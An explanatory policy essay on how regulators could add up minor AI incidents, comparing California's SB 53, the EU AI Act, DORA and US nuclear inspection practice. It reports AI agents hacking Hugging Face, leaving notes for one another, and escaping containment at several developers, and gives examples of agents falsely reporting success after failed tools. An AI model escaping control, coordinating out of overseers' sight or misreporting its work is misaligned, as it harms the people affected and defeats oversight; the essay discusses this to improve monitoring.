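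With roughly 700 million weekly users, an increase from 0.07% to 0.09% would mean about 140,000 more people each week. That change is too large to be due to chance, but a new method of detecting the signs could easily produce it. A developer would have to run the old and new methods side by side before trusting the trend.

Setting a tolerance based on change also means accepting the starting level as normal. If 500,000 affected people is already too many, a steady rate should not reassure anyone. The Bank of England's rules on operational disruption avoid this problem by requiring firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. An AI regulator could likewise combine an alarm for sudden rises with a fixed ceiling, but it would have to set a number for acceptable harm, which many people would rather leave unstated.

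### Reporting laws in California and Europe

The main AI reporting laws concentrate on severe events, while a European rule for financial firms also adds up minor ones.

| Rule | When a company must report | Treatment of repeated minor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly after death, injury or a catastrophe | No rule for adding them up |
| EU AI Act | After serious harm or a breach of certain fundamental rights | No working method for adding them up |
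| EU financial rules (DORA) | When an incident crosses set thresholds | They can count as one major incident |

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four things:

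- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If one fault caused $2 million of damage at each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single company's loss would come near the threshold. The law does not define "single incident", so the state might argue that all the losses from one fault count as a single incident, while a developer would probably argue that each company's loss is a separate one.

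The July breach tested the law within a year. The state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the breach and then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information.

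That wording would cover near misses, because it applies to what the conduct could do. It would clearly have covered the attack in July, but probably not the notes that agents left for one another in May, which stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. It also contains no rule for adding up minor events.

The state can still act under other laws. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and few minor incidents would justify one.

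California could learn more from the reports it already receives. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. Because that report will cover only incidents serious enough to qualify, it can't reveal patterns among lesser ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that the triage of incident information is one of the choices that will shape how California's law works, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

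The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to a person's health. Gomez and colleagues point out that harm must normally have occurred before an incident qualifies, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. The Act states that a powerful model's risks can spread "at scale across the value chain", but it does not explain how to detect a pattern of minor incidents.

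Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance. Under the code, a company that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Because the regulator receives these data only after a serious incident, they are more useful for explaining incidents than for preventing them.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at EU financial firms. It treats minor incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they appear to have the same root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Meeting those criteria normally requires crossing more than one threshold. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and costs above €100,000.

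A faulty update might cause three outages at a bank in four months, each locking out a different 40,000 clients and costing €40,000. No single outage crosses either threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000. If they disrupt an important service, the bank has to report them as one major incident.

An AI law could copy this rule fairly easily, with agent runs or users in place of clients. But the rule relies on the firm to identify the root cause. A bank can usually trace an outage to an update, whereas an AI developer may not know whether two strange actions have the same root cause. The developer also has a reason to describe them as unrelated, which would be a form of threshold gaming.

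### Repeated minor findings at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has grouped inspection findings by the behaviour behind them, even when they share no technical fault. For many years, its inspectors have given each finding at a plant a colour, with green meaning very low safety significance. They also record the behaviour behind it, such as ignoring a written procedure or leaving a known problem unrepaired. When several findings over a year involve the same behaviour, the regulator can treat them as a common theme and press the plant's operator to address it, even if all of them were green.

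One worker might leave a valve in the wrong position, another might skip a log entry, and a third might use an outdated drawing. The three errors involve different equipment, so an engineer looking for a faulty part would find no connection. But all three workers failed to follow a procedure, and the same habit could matter much more during an emergency.

AI agents can share habits too. One agent may claim to have sent an email after the email tool failed, while another may invent a hotel's address after a failed search. An AI company could label both incidents "reports success after a failure" and count them together. If the label became common, the company would have a reason to look for the cause in training before an agent falsely reported that a backup had succeeded.

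### Unreliable records and missing totals

Critics of these methods can point out that a total is only as reliable as the records behind it. In MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, usually labeled "fair", on a weighted form of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings. Incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience probably contributed.

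Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is a low standard, but a model can be more consistent over time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average when it reclassified an incident. Consistency helps with tracking trends because a rater who always scores one level too low can still detect a rise.

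Changing the rater can create a false trend, so a company that replaces its monitor has to rescore old incidents with the new one. The MIT project plans to do this for every report in its database. Rescoring cannot recover incidents that nobody reported, and the number of public reports also depends on which stories journalists cover.

Outsiders usually don't know the total amount of use either. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 200 a year while use triples, the incident rate has fallen by a third. Analysts can compare self-driving cars by incidents per mile because they know how far the cars have travelled. SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, a description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not how many people or agents were using the model.

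Developers know their own totals, so this objection applies more to public databases than to monitoring within a company. But a total can mislead if it mixes easy and dangerous work. Ten million runs that summarise emails could hide a high failure rate among 10,000 runs that transfer money. A regulator that asked for totals would need them broken down by type of task, and companies may regard that breakdown as a trade secret.

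Comparing incidents across companies could reveal problems that no single company can see. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their models within days of OpenAI's announcement. Each company might treat its own escape as a local security fault, but together the escapes suggest a more general problem with how developers contain their agents. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers share anonymised data to make such comparisons possible.

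Shared data from developers would still leave gaps. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the stress test's Russian influence campaigns using evidence from outside AI companies' logs. Even complete access to every developer's records would not have revealed that pattern.

### Privacy and alarms that never switch off

People may reasonably object to software that searches years of their conversations for patterns. Adding up risk by user requires a record of what each person did, but the other methods can work with less. The software can keep only the type of incident, the date and the probable cause, then delete the conversation. It can also leave out of its summaries any group with fewer than, say, 1,000 users, so that they don't identify anyone.

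That protection also means that a group of 1,000 will hide a harm that affects 50 people or a plot that involves three. Random checks are more intrusive, since somebody has to read real conversations. A company can limit these checks to its own agents' work or ask users for permission, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no records, so it cannot add up incidents from their use.

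A company that lowers its thresholds until it catches every slow trend may find that several alarms are always active, and staff will learn to ignore them. The English hospital system limits this by waiting at least nine months before sending a trust another letter about the same condition. Without this rule it would send many repeat letters, since 37% of all alerts concerned a trust and condition that had more than one alert within 12 months.

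The regulator also seemed to treat repeat alerts differently. It pursued 44% of alerts when the trust had already had one for the same condition in the previous year, compared with 79% of other alerts. Trusts reported problems with care in 52% of the pursued cases with repeated alerts and 75% of those with a single alert. Hospitals may have already fixed the problem, some alerts may have recurred because the patients were unusually ill, or the people investigating may have grown tired of the subject.

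A quiet period can conceal a new problem that affects the same rate. An AI company could reduce this danger by letting the alarm sound again if the rate rises well above the level that first triggered it. For example, if 460 events start an investigation, 600 could interrupt the quiet period. Each silenced alarm should also have a named owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to decide again whether to tolerate the higher rate.
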